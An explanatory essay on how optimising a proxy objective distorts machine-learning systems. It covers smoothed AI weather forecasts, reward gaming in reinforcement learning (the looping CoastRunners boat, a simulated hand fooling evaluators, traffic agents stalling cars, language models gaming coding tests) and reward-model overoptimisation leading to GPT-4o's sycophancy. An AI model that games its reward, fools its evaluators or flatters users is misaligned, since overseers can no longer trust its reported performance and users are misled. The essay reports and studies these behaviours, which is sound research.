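The correlation falls as a forecast reaches further ahead, and it falls fastest for small features. A pressure system thousands of kilometres wide may be predictable for many days, but the finer detail inside it is not. Training on squared error therefore flattens fine detail first, and more so with each day of the forecast. Subich and colleagues measured this in GraphCast's forecasts for 2022. Five days ahead, patterns with a wavelength of 1,250 km had lost a quarter of their energy, a measure of how strongly they vary, and finer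 patterns had lost more. They concede that the one-quarter cut-off is somewhat arbitrary.

Meteorologists knew about the double penalty long before neural networks, but it did less harm when they used squared error only to check forecasts. A simulation produces sharp weather because it follows the physics, regardless of how it is later scored. A network trained on squared error can lower it by smoothing as well as by forecasting better, so comparing the network's score with a simulation's no longer measures skill alone. This is close to Goodhart's original point about measures that become targets. To account for smoothing, GraphCast's designers repeated the comparison with optimal blurring, and Subich and colleagues report that GraphCast's advantage was not just an artefact of smoothing.

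### Changing the loss

Subich and colleagues also designed a loss that doesn't reward smoothing. It splits each weather map into waves of different lengths, much as sound can be split into notes, and penalizes two kinds of error separately at each length. Strength errors occur when the forecast waves are too weak or too strong, and position errors occur when their peaks are in the wrong places. In ordinary squared error, the position penalty is multiplied by the strength of the forecast waves, so a network can reduce it by weakening them. The new loss multiplies it by the strength of the forecast waves or the real waves, whichever is greater.

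If the forecast waves have a correlation of 0.5 with real waves of strength 1, a full-strength forecast scores 1 under either loss. Halving the forecast's strength lowers ordinary squared error to 0.75 but raises the new loss to 1.25.

Training GraphCast further with this loss took about 26 GPU-days, a small fraction of the roughly one GPU-year that comparable models need from scratch. The finest detail the model could represent realistically went from 1,250 km to about 160 km. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the original model is limited by too little detail and the new one by too much. For Hurricane Ian in 2022, both versions predicted the storm's position to within about 125 km five days ahead, but the original made the storm far too weak. Across the tropical cyclones of June to September 2022, the two versions located storms equally well. The original's winds were too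 weak by a margin that grew with lead time, while the new version's winds stayed about as close to observations as those in ECMWF's analyses, which are also somewhat too weak.

This is the clearest evidence that the loss causes much of the weakness, because the two versions have the same design and the extra training used data that the original had already learned from. Smoothing hardly affects a cyclone's track, because large-scale winds steer the storm, but it weakens the strongest winds, which are in a small core. Heat is also spread over large areas, and Subich and colleagues found realistic temperature extremes in both versions.

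### Other reasons for weak storms

*AIFS-TC* (Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2026) checked AIFS Single against 70 tropical cyclones from 2025. The model's forecasts of maximum wind were too low by an average of 28.8 knots, or about 53 km/h. The average size of the errors was 28.9 knots, so nearly all of them were underestimates. When storms strengthened rapidly, the shortfall was 71.1 knots.

Part of that last figure comes from selecting only storms that turned out to strengthen unusually fast. Even sensible forecasts will be too low for such storms, and the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts were 19.7 knots too low in the same cases. The remaining 51 knots or so are a better measure of what was wrong with the network.

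Allen and colleagues blame the coarse grid as well as the training, since points a quarter of a degree apart cannot represent a cyclone's inner core. They then trained a second model to correct the wind speeds from the AIFS forecast and recent estimates of the storm's strength. This cut the average error to 10.8 knots, close to the 10.2 knots of a specialised Google DeepMind model. Much of the information needed to judge a storm's strength was therefore still available, although some of it came from the recent estimates rather than the smoothed forecast.

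The training data are a further cause. *TCBench* (2026), a benchmark for cyclone forecasts, notes that ERA5 understates the intensity of tropical cyclones, so a network that reproduced it perfectly would still forecast weak storms. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found signs of this in two newer Google DeepMind models, GenCast and FGN, which produce many possible forecasts instead of one average. Both models were trained first on ERA5 and later on ECMWF's operational analyses. For storms in 2025, they still tended to give weaker peak winds than the operational analyses, and their range of winds looked more like ERA5's. Chalumeau and colleagues caution that this resemblance does not prove that ERA5 caused the weaker winds.

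### Can networks forecast what they have never seen?

A network might also fail on extremes because its training data contain so few of them. Physical equations apply to a record-breaking storm as they do to any other, whereas a network has only a few decades of examples to learn from. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues found that a physics-based model forecast record-breaking weather better than AI models did, which gives this explanation some support.

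That comparison used single forecasts, so it didn't separate whether a model forecasts a record from whether it correctly estimates the chance of one. A network trained on squared error will seldom forecast a record even if it estimates that chance correctly, because it is trained to predict the average outcome, which is less extreme. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) found that ECMWF's physics-based model predicted records much more often than AI models. The physics-based model does well when judged only on the occasions when a record fell, while the AI models generally do better on scores that penalise false alarms more heavily than misses. The study attributed most of this disagreement to calibration, meaning how well the forecast values match what then happens, and found that the models contained similar amounts of information.

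*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) removed the calibration problem by using the same statistical method to convert each model's single forecasts into probabilities. GraphCast and another network, FuXi, then gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings, and the ranking barely changed at record-breaking thresholds.

Neural networks that forecast a range of outcomes allow a more direct test. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, found that these networks forecast record heat over land better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in every region and at every lead time they considered. *Beyond the record* (2026) reports similar results for most of the variables it examined, even for values beyond local historical records.

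Given these results, scarce data probably doesn't explain most of the weakness in single forecasts. The results don't show how networks would handle weather unlike anything on Earth in the training period, because a record for one town may be an ordinary day somewhere else, and a network could have learned about it from there.

### Training on a range of outcomes

An ensemble is a set of forecasts for the same time, each a possible outcome. To train a network to produce one, engineers need a loss that rewards the right amount of disagreement between its members. A common choice is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. For two members that forecast a and b when the true value is y, one version is

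CRPS = ½(|a − y| + |b − y|) − ½|a − b|

The first part is the average error, and the second gives credit for disagreement. Lower scores are better.

Suppose a place will get either 0 or 50 mm of rain, with equal chances. If both members forecast the mean of 25 mm, each is wrong by 25 and they don't disagree, so the score is always 25. If each member instead picks 0 or 50 at random, they differ half the time, and the score is then the average error of 25 minus 25 for their disagreement, or 0. The other half of the time they agree, and score 0 if they are right or 50 if they are wrong. The average score is 12.5, so the sharp forecasts beat the mean. If the rainfall were certain to be 25 mm, the random members would still average 12.5, but two members at 25 would score 0. Disagreement improves the average score only when the outcome is uncertain. The CRPS is a proper score, which means that,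 on average, no forecast does better than the true probabilities.

The two-member formula gives a score of zero whenever one member is exactly right, however wrong the other is. *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) introduced an "almost fair" version to avoid this problem, and ECMWF used it to train an ensemble network, AIFS ENS. Lang and Magnusson report in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that training used two members at a time, though the finished network can generate any number from different random noise. AIFS ENS improved on the physics-based ensemble by up to 25% for upper-air conditions but was worse for wind speed near the ground. When Storm Hans brought up to 446 mm of rain in a day to the southern Alps in April 2025, individual members of both ensembles underestimated the peak, and those of AIFS ENS did so by more. Lang and Magnusson think its coarser grid, about 30 km against 9 km, is a likely reason.

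Because the CRPS usually scores each place and quantity separately, it does not directly measure whether an ensemble member is plausible as a whole weather map. FGN was trained on such a score, yet Chalumeau and colleagues found that its cyclones had nearly the right relationship between wind and pressure, with a rank correlation of −0.83, compared with −0.88 in ECMWF's analyses. *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model* (2025) proposes scoring forecasts at more than one spatial scale, which can reduce spurious variation.

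GenCast is a diffusion model, so it generates each possible outcome by removing noise in steps. This requires 39 runs of the network for every 12 hours of forecast, whereas FGN needs one run for every six hours. For 41 cyclones in 2025, FGN gave the storm's actual positions a higher probability than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble did in about 90% of cases, and GenCast did so in 78%.

### What weather services use

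ECMWF put AIFS Single into operation in February 2025. On 1 July it added AIFS ENS, which produces 51 forecasts at a time, and it runs both alongside its physics-based system (ECMWF, 2025). ECMWF upgraded the two networks on 12 May 2026, adopted the multi-scale loss for the ensemble, and stopped its experimental runs of GraphCast and three other outside models. *Implementation of AIFS v2* (Clare, Hahner and colleagues) reports that the new AIFS Single produces somewhat less smooth forecasts and more realistic vertical air movements. These improvements did not translate directly into better scores, so an engineer who looked only at the scores could have missed them.

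The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration runs a single-forecast network, an ensemble network, and a hybrid that combines AI with its existing physics-based ensemble. Jacobs reports in *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power* that the agency is still working on these systems' hurricane forecasts. The National Hurricane Center began using AI models in June 2025, and in 2026 it added Google DeepMind's model to some of the blends that guide its track and intensity forecasts, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*. KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) reports that this model correctly forecast that Hurricane Isaias would head towards the western Florida Panhandle in October 2026, when conventional models first pointed to Louisiana. Human forecasters still compare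 the models and write the official forecast.

### When the mean is the right forecast

Some users need a smooth forecast. In the five-cell example, suppose all the rain drains into one reservoir, whose manager wants to know the total. The smooth map gives the correct total, because five cells with 10 mm each receive as much water as one cell with 50. A map with the storm in a single cell gives the same total but also a false impression of where the rain will fall. The mean is also the best single number for anyone whose costs grow with the square of the error.

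A flood agency that issues warnings at 30 mm would never issue one based on the smooth map, although one of the five cells is certain to flood. Lowering the threshold to 10 mm would not solve the problem, because a forecast of 10 mm could also mean steady light rain everywhere. The agency needs to know that each cell has a 20% chance of 50 mm, so that it can weigh the consequences of a false alarm against those of a missed flood.

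An ensemble can serve both users, because the reservoir manager can average its members and the flood agency can see the range of outcomes, which it could not recover from an average alone. The remaining case for training on squared error is mostly practical. Moldovan and colleagues point out that models trained this way are cheaper to train, which makes them attractive for testing new features, and that they can still give useful forecasts of extreme events.

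## Game scores and simulated rewards

Weather networks learn from records of what the atmosphere did, but some tasks have no record of correct behaviour. For these, engineers often use reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a reward, which a formula or a game calculates. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward, and usually gives later rewards slightly less weight by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is just below 1. An agent can raise this total through any behaviour its surroundings allow, including behaviour the designers never imagined.

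### The boat that never finished

In the computer game CoastRunners, players race boats round a course and try to finish quickly and ahead of the others. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the company assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing.

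The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared after being hit. It turned in a large circle, timing its movement to hit the targets just as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% more on average than human players.

Looping can earn more points than racing, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose each target is worth 100 points, a boat that completes the course hits 50 targets, and the game stops after 200 seconds. Completing the course earns 5,000 points. If a circuit of the lagoon takes 10 seconds and hits three targets, the boat can make 20 circuits and earn 6,000 points. A bonus of 1,500 points for finishing would make racing the better choice, but if the game lasted a minute longer, looping would earn another 1,800 points and again be better.

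The score was probably a fair guide to racing skill among human players, since those who want to win hit targets on their way to the finish. Nothing in the agent's training favoured finishing, so it ended up playing in a way that made its score unrelated to its progress in the race. This is the extremal variant of Goodhart's law.

OpenAI suggested having agents imitate human players, most of whom would try to finish, or having people judge the agents' runs. Agents can exploit human judgement too. For example, a simulated hand learned to fool its evaluator about whether it was grasping an object.

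### A brick turned upside down

OpenAI adopted a score that game designers had written for people, but engineers who write their own rewards can also get them wrong. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. The obvious reward is 1 when the bricks are stacked and 0 otherwise. The agent learned nothing with that reward, because random movements of six joints and three fingers are very unlikely to stack two bricks, and without any successes it had no reward to learn from.

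Popov and colleagues therefore used reward shaping, adding smaller rewards for completing parts of the task, such as 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the brick and 0.25 for lifting it at least 3 cm. While designing these rewards, they calculated the one for grasping from the wrong point on the brick, which Krakovna and colleagues identify as the underside. Flipping the brick over raises its underside by the height of the brick, so the agent could collect the reward that way instead of lifting the brick.

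Two other versions also failed. In one, the agent learned a grip unsuitable for stacking. In the other, it never stacked the bricks, because the reward for grasping would have stopped before the reward for stacking began.

Popov and colleagues mention all three problems in one sentence, as hazards they overcame during development. Their finished policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions. They also found a way to use the simple reward of 1 for success, by starting training runs at various points along the path of a controller that could already do the task, so that the agent often began close to success. That method requires a working controller or a human demonstrator.

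A complete description of a stacked brick includes conditions that most people would take for granted and not think to write down. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the brick's top face must be above its bottom face, and that its bottom face must line up with the top of the other brick.

### Bodies that fell over

Like intermediate rewards, a score for the final result can be wrong. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects examples from simulated evolution, in which a program generates a population of designs, scores each one with a formula called a fitness function, and makes randomly altered copies of the best.

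In 1994 Karl Sims used this method to evolve creatures built from connected blocks. He wanted them to find ways to move over land, so he scored each one by its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. Evolution could change their bodies as well as their movements, and it produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of which also somersaulted to travel further.

If a tower 20 metres tall topples while its foot stays in place, its middle lands about 10 metres to one side, an average of 1 metre per second over the ten seconds. A taller tower would score more if it landed in time. Sims closed the loophole by letting each creature settle before scoring began, so it had already lost the energy stored in its height.

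Peter Krcah had difficulty breeding simulated creatures that jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This produced some real jumpers, about 15 cm tall, that rose about 7 cm off the ground, but also some tall towers that didn't move at all. He then scored each creature by the greatest height reached by the block that had started lowest. Some very tall creatures now scored almost ten times better. They had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. The new formula looked like a great success from the scores alone, and Krcah discovered the problem only when he watched the creatures move.

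### Intermediate rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

When success is too rare to learn from, engineers need some way to reward progress. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to do this without changing which policy is best. The designer assigns a number φ(s), called a potential, to every state s. It could be the distance to the finish with a minus sign, so that it rises as the agent gets closer. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

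F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

If later rewards count in full, γ is 1, and the extra rewards for moving from s₀ to s₁ and then to s₂ add up to

[φ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + [φ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] = φ(s₂) − φ(s₀)

The value for the middle state cancels out, and the same happens on a longer route. The total depends only on where the agent starts and ends, so a route that returns to its starting point earns nothing extra.

If γ is below 1, the added rewards sum to γᵀφ(s_T) − φ(s₀) after T steps. The first term shrinks towards zero as the run continues, leaving −φ(s₀), which is the same for every policy and so cannot change which one is best. In tasks that end, φ must also have the same value at every possible ending.

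*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives the example of a cyclist who has to pass through a row of places to reach a goal worth 100 points, losing 1 point for each move. If the designer adds 3 points for each move in the right direction, a move forward earns 2 points and a move back still loses 1. Riding forward and back again then earns 1 point, so the cyclist can score more by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal. Suppose the designer instead gives each place a value φ, which rises by 3 from each place to the next, and adds the change in φ to the reward for each move. A move forward still earns 2 points, but a move back now loses 4, so the round trip loses 2 points, as it did without the extra reward.

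Klassen cites a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

The boat's points are not potential-based, for the same reason. After a circuit of the lagoon, the boat is back where it started and the same targets are standing, so potential-based rewards would add up to zero if γ is 1. In the invented example, the boat earned 300 points instead. Deducting 100 points whenever a target reappeared could have made the points potential-based. But OpenAI would also have needed a reward for finishing, since potential-based rewards only help an agent find the policy that some other reward already makes best.

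Ng and colleagues also proved that any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or rescaling the whole reward may produce a worse policy, unless the designer knows more about the task. Even so, robotics researchers have mostly used ordinary shaping. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared the two on a humanoid robot and found that the potential-based form sped up learning only marginally but was less sensitive to the size of the rewards.

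The guarantee doesn't help if the original reward is wrong. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a simulated floor of 25 cells, four with dirt and another with a bin. The agent could carry dirt to the bin or cover it with a rug, and its reward came from a sensor that counted the cells that did not look dirty. Potential-based rewards guided it towards the dirt. The trained agent covered two patches and delivered nothing to the bin, yet its reward from the sensor was 23 out of a possible 24.

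Osei then penalised the agent for covering dirt or failing to deliver it, and added examples of proper cleaning to the training data. The new agent covered no dirt and delivered two of the four patches, but its sensor score was again 23. An engineer who saw only that score could not have told the two agents apart. Osei built the loophole deliberately and trained the agents on a single layout, so the experiment illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how common it is.

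### Do stronger agents do worse?

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made an early systematic attempt to find out whether gaming gets worse as agents improve, which stories about single agents do not show. They used four simulations: road traffic, pandemic restrictions in a population modelled on Austin, Texas, insulin doses for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. For each, they wrote a "true" reward to represent the intended goal and one or more flawed proxies. They trained agents on nine proxies in all and measured how well each agent did on both its proxy and the true reward.

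Their main test was to increase the size of the networks by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, depending on the simulation.

| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Was the change abrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
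| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Gives health too little weight | No | No |
| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and in four of those cases the change was abrupt. It fell for one of the four proxies that included the right considerations but gave them the wrong weights, and for four of the five that measured something different or only part of what mattered. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, but the difference suggests that designers should worry more about what an objective leaves out than about its exact weights.

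Pan and colleagues varied other aspects of an agent's ability in some of the simulations. In Riverraid, longer training first raised both the proxy and the true reward, then raised the proxy while the true reward fell, even though larger networks had not lowered the true reward there. In the traffic simulation, finer control over acceleration left the proxy roughly unchanged but lowered the true reward. In the pandemic simulation, more infection testing gave the agent better information but slightly lowered the true reward.

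The clearest abrupt change occurred in a task where cars join a highway from a side road. The agent controlled some of the cars and was rewarded for the average speed of all traffic. Agents with small networks merged their cars, which briefly slowed the others. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the side road and left them there.

Suppose there are 19 cars on the highway and one waiting to join. If it joins, all 20 cars slow to 20 metres per second, so the average speed is 20. If it stops permanently, the other 19 can travel at 25, and the average rises to 19 × 25 / 20 = 23.75, even though the stopped car never reaches its destination. Merging and stopping are distinct strategies, which helps explain why behaviour can change suddenly once an agent can find the one that scores better. Pan and colleagues conclude that extending a trend from weaker agents would not have given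 enough warning of the change.

Two of their other cases are more debatable. In the pandemic simulation, agents with larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. They did worse on the true reward because it included the political damage from restricting people before infections were visible. In the insulin simulation, agents with larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, and the true reward was based on the expected cost of treatment to a patient with little money. Some people would prefer the behaviour of the agents with larger networks in both cases. The results show that an agent will neglect whatever its objective omits, but whether the outcome is worse depends on how Pan and colleagues defined the goal.

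In most of the cases that Pan and colleagues checked, proxy and true reward were still positively correlated in the trained agents, so the proxies were not obviously bad. Bad policies were also hard to detect automatically. The researchers tried three methods that compared an agent's actions with those of a trusted agent. On at least one of five tests, each method had less than a 60% chance of ranking a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, when guessing would give 50%.

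### What later tests found

Researchers have since used the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulations to test remedies. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, started from a "base policy", an ordinary way of doing the task, such as a standard model of human driving. They count a reward as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward in the situations the base policy produces. By their definition, reward hacking occurs when training on the proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy did.

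Their remedy is to penalise the agent for reaching situations that are rare under the base policy. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a side road, so an agent that does this gets a large penalty. The table shows the true reward for four policies. Values closer to zero are better, and those for traffic and insulin are in thousands.

| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
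| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Trained on the proxy with the penalty | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

With the penalty, the agents beat the base policy in all three simulations. They came close to the best attainable result in traffic and insulin but gained little in the pandemic simulation. The table gives results for the best penalty strength, which would be hard for an engineer to find if they couldn't measure the true reward.

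For insulin, Laidlaw and colleagues reversed Pan and colleagues' roles for the two rewards, making health the true reward and having the proxy emphasise the cost of insulin. They also found that penalising unusual actions was not enough. An agent that gives slightly less insulin at each step acts almost like the base policy, but over time it can take the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

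Pan and colleagues used small networks, some with only a handful of units in a layer. Tests on language models in 2026 have given mixed results for stronger systems. *SpecBench* (2026) found that stronger models tended to game coding tasks less, though none stopped entirely. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger models did better work according to a panel of independent judges. But the panel rejected a growing share of their new gains, and that share grew about as fast as it did for smaller models.

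Abrupt changes have also reappeared. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that gaming emerged only above a certain model size in its coding tests. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found a sharp rise in gaming when tasks grew to five linked steps. It attributes the rise to the structure of the tasks, because agents could no longer check their own work from that point. A more capable system can be better at finding both the intended solution and the loophole, so there is no reason to expect one trend across all tasks.

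### Bugs and funny stories

A sceptic could object that many of these cases are software bugs, or that researchers repeat them because they are funny. The second objection is fair if the cases are used to judge how often objectives fail. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions and call the result a "greatest hits" collection. They believe that a mismatch between what researchers meant to select and what they did select is probably the most common surprise in their field, but a set of hand-picked anecdotes cannot confirm this. Pan and colleagues reported the four proxies that caused no harm as well as the five that did, but they built all nine to be flawed, so their results do not show how often ordinary objectives fail.

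The main cases here did not depend on bugs. CoastRunners awarded points as its designers intended, the brick obeyed the simulated physics, and a real tower also moves sideways when it falls. Lehman and colleagues put true bugs in a separate category. In one, Sims's swimming creatures twitched small body parts so quickly that errors in the simulator's arithmetic propelled them through the water.

Krakovna and colleagues argue that even such bugs are relevant to real tasks. They discuss a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk, but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They trace this failure to the designer's false assumption about how the simulated world worked, and argue that real tasks rest on similar assumptions. For example, the designer of a traffic management system might assume, perhaps without considering the question, that the routing software has no security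 flaws, but a capable agent could find one.

Loopholes can therefore exist outside simulators, but it does not follow that agents will often find them there. The brick-stacking agent needed up to 10 million steps of practice, and a real boat could not catch fire repeatedly during training. Physical trials are slow and expensive, and people are more likely to notice when something goes wrong. These obstacles are weaker when engineers train a system in simulation before using it, or when the task is carried out in software, because failed attempts are then quick and inexpensive.

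Simulator bugs can also affect real designs. In 1997 Robert Feldt used simulated evolution to design software for the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. Almost at once it produced nearly perfect scores, even for heavy bombers. Feldt investigated because the results had come too easily, and found that the programs were applying forces so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory. The simulator sometimes recorded the force as zero, which counted as a perfectly gentle stop. On a real carrier, the same software would have subjected the aircraft and its pilot to an enormous force.

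## Training chatbots on human approval

Nobody has written a formula that scores how helpful an answer is, so designers train chatbots on human judgement. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and training adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes human approval the objective, but people sometimes approve of answers that are wrong or bad for them.

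### Judging instead of specifying

A person can recognise a clean table without being able to define one in terms of a robot's sensor readings. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) therefore trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents without showing them any score. Human evaluators watched pairs of one- or two-second clips of an agent's behaviour and chose the better one, usually within five seconds.

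A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 such choices, which took one person less than an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), writing a reward for the backflip by hand took two hours and gave a less elegant result.

Agents trained on human judgement sometimes outperformed those trained on a task's built-in reward. In the racing game Enduro, players score by passing other cars, which an agent rarely manages by acting at random. The evaluators tended to favour any progress towards passing a car, so their choices in effect rewarded the agent before it scored. The agent trained on these choices outperformed a standard agent trained on the game's score.

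The simulated hand that learned to fool its evaluators came from the same project. It was supposed to grasp a ball, but it moved between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to do so. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth. This worked because someone had noticed the trick and knew what information the evaluators lacked.

### From choices to a reward

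Reinforcement learning needs far more scores than people can provide, so the reward model generalises from a limited number of choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the difference between two scores determines how likely a person is to prefer answer A to answer B:

probability of preferring A = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If responses A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 50%. The chance rises to 73% if A scores 1 point more than B, and to 88% if it scores 2 points more. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts who will win.

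The loss for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the person's choice. If the model assigned answer A an 88% chance of being chosen, the loss is about 0.13 if the person chose A and about 2.13 if they chose B. Training lowers the average loss by raising the scores of answers that people choose and lowering the scores of those they reject.

Evaluators' choices don't record their reasons. If evaluators prefer confident answers as well as accurate ones, the reward model learns to score both highly. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe this as compression, because a single number has to represent many values that depend on context.

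A reward model can also become outdated. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, their agent for the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so rallies went on and on. The reward model had learned only part of the goal from the early clips. Collecting new comparisons throughout training reduces the problem, because people then judge the behaviour the agent has developed.

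### The penalty for drifting

To train a chatbot this way, engineers usually begin with a language model that has already learned from examples of good answers. They then adjust it to maximise

average reward − λ × KL divergence from the starting model

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new model's behaviour has moved from the starting model's. To calculate it, one divides the probability of each answer the new model might give by that answer's probability under the starting model, then takes the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms, weighted by how often the new model gives each answer.

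Suppose the starting model gives a plain answer half the time and a flattering answer half the time, and training raises the share of flattering answers to 90%. The divergence is

0.9 × log(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.37

The divergence measures how far training has moved the model's answer probabilities from where they started, and it is zero if nothing has changed. For each unit of divergence, λ points are subtracted from the reward. Under this penalty, the best possible model gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/λ), where r is the reward model's score for that answer. If two answers start out equally likely and the reward model scores the flattering one 1 point higher, the flattering answer's probability rises from 50% to 73% when λ is 1, to 88% when λ is 0.5, and to more than 99.99% when λ is 0.1.

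The penalty keeps the chatbot close to the kind of text that the reward model scores most reliably. But it applies equally to good and bad changes, so it slows the move towards flattery but does not reverse it.

### How far a reward model can be pushed

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured what happens as training moves a language model further from its starting point. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. This "gold" model chose between pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned from its choices. Gao and colleagues could then optimise a language model against one of the smaller models and check the gold score at any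 point.

They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n selection, leaves the language model unchanged, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Its KL divergence depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Choosing the best of 10 answers gives a divergence of 1.4, and the best of 1,000 gives 5.9. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed the curve

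true reward = d(α − βd)

where the starting model scores zero. The first coefficient, α, sets how quickly the true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, the true reward peaks at 2.5 when d is 5. It is back to zero when d is 10, and beyond that the selected answers are worse than the starting model's. These values are only for illustration, since reaching d = 5 would mean choosing among about 200 billion answers. If β is 0.25, the peak comes at d = 2, which takes about 150 answers.

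Gao and colleagues chose this formula after testing values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the best fit was

true reward = d(α − β log d)

which falls more gradually after its peak. In both cases the score from the smaller reward model kept climbing while the gold score fell.

Regressional Goodhart with bell-shaped errors cannot explain the decline, because it would only slow the rise in the true reward. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on.

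Larger reward models had a smaller β. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from the training than one with 1.2 billion, but its true reward peaked at almost the same divergence. The larger model was therefore no more prone to this kind of gaming, though two sizes are too few to show a trend.

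At a given divergence, the KL penalty raised the score from the smaller reward model but did not change the gold score, so it was like stopping the training earlier. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Some newer methods train the chatbot directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods also over-optimise, and that the curve for reinforcement learning fits their results well. The study used GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality. Correcting for the length of answers did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

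*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) relates the damage to the amount of human feedback. With M comparisons and a permitted KL divergence of K, performance is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

Once K exceeds log M, moving further from the starting model does not improve performance. Raising this limit takes many more comparisons because the logarithm grows slowly. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million doubles log M, which raises the best attainable performance by only about 41%. The formula closely fitted experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters.

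All these experiments used a model as the judge. They measure how far a reward model's judgements differ from the judge's, but not how far people's judgements differ from what is good for them. A reward model that perfectly predicted people's judgements would still reproduce their mistakes.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI encountered that second gap with GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The company released an update over 24 and 25 April 2025, and the new version was markedly sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. It also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

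By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night, to limit the damage, it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of two accounts OpenAI published.

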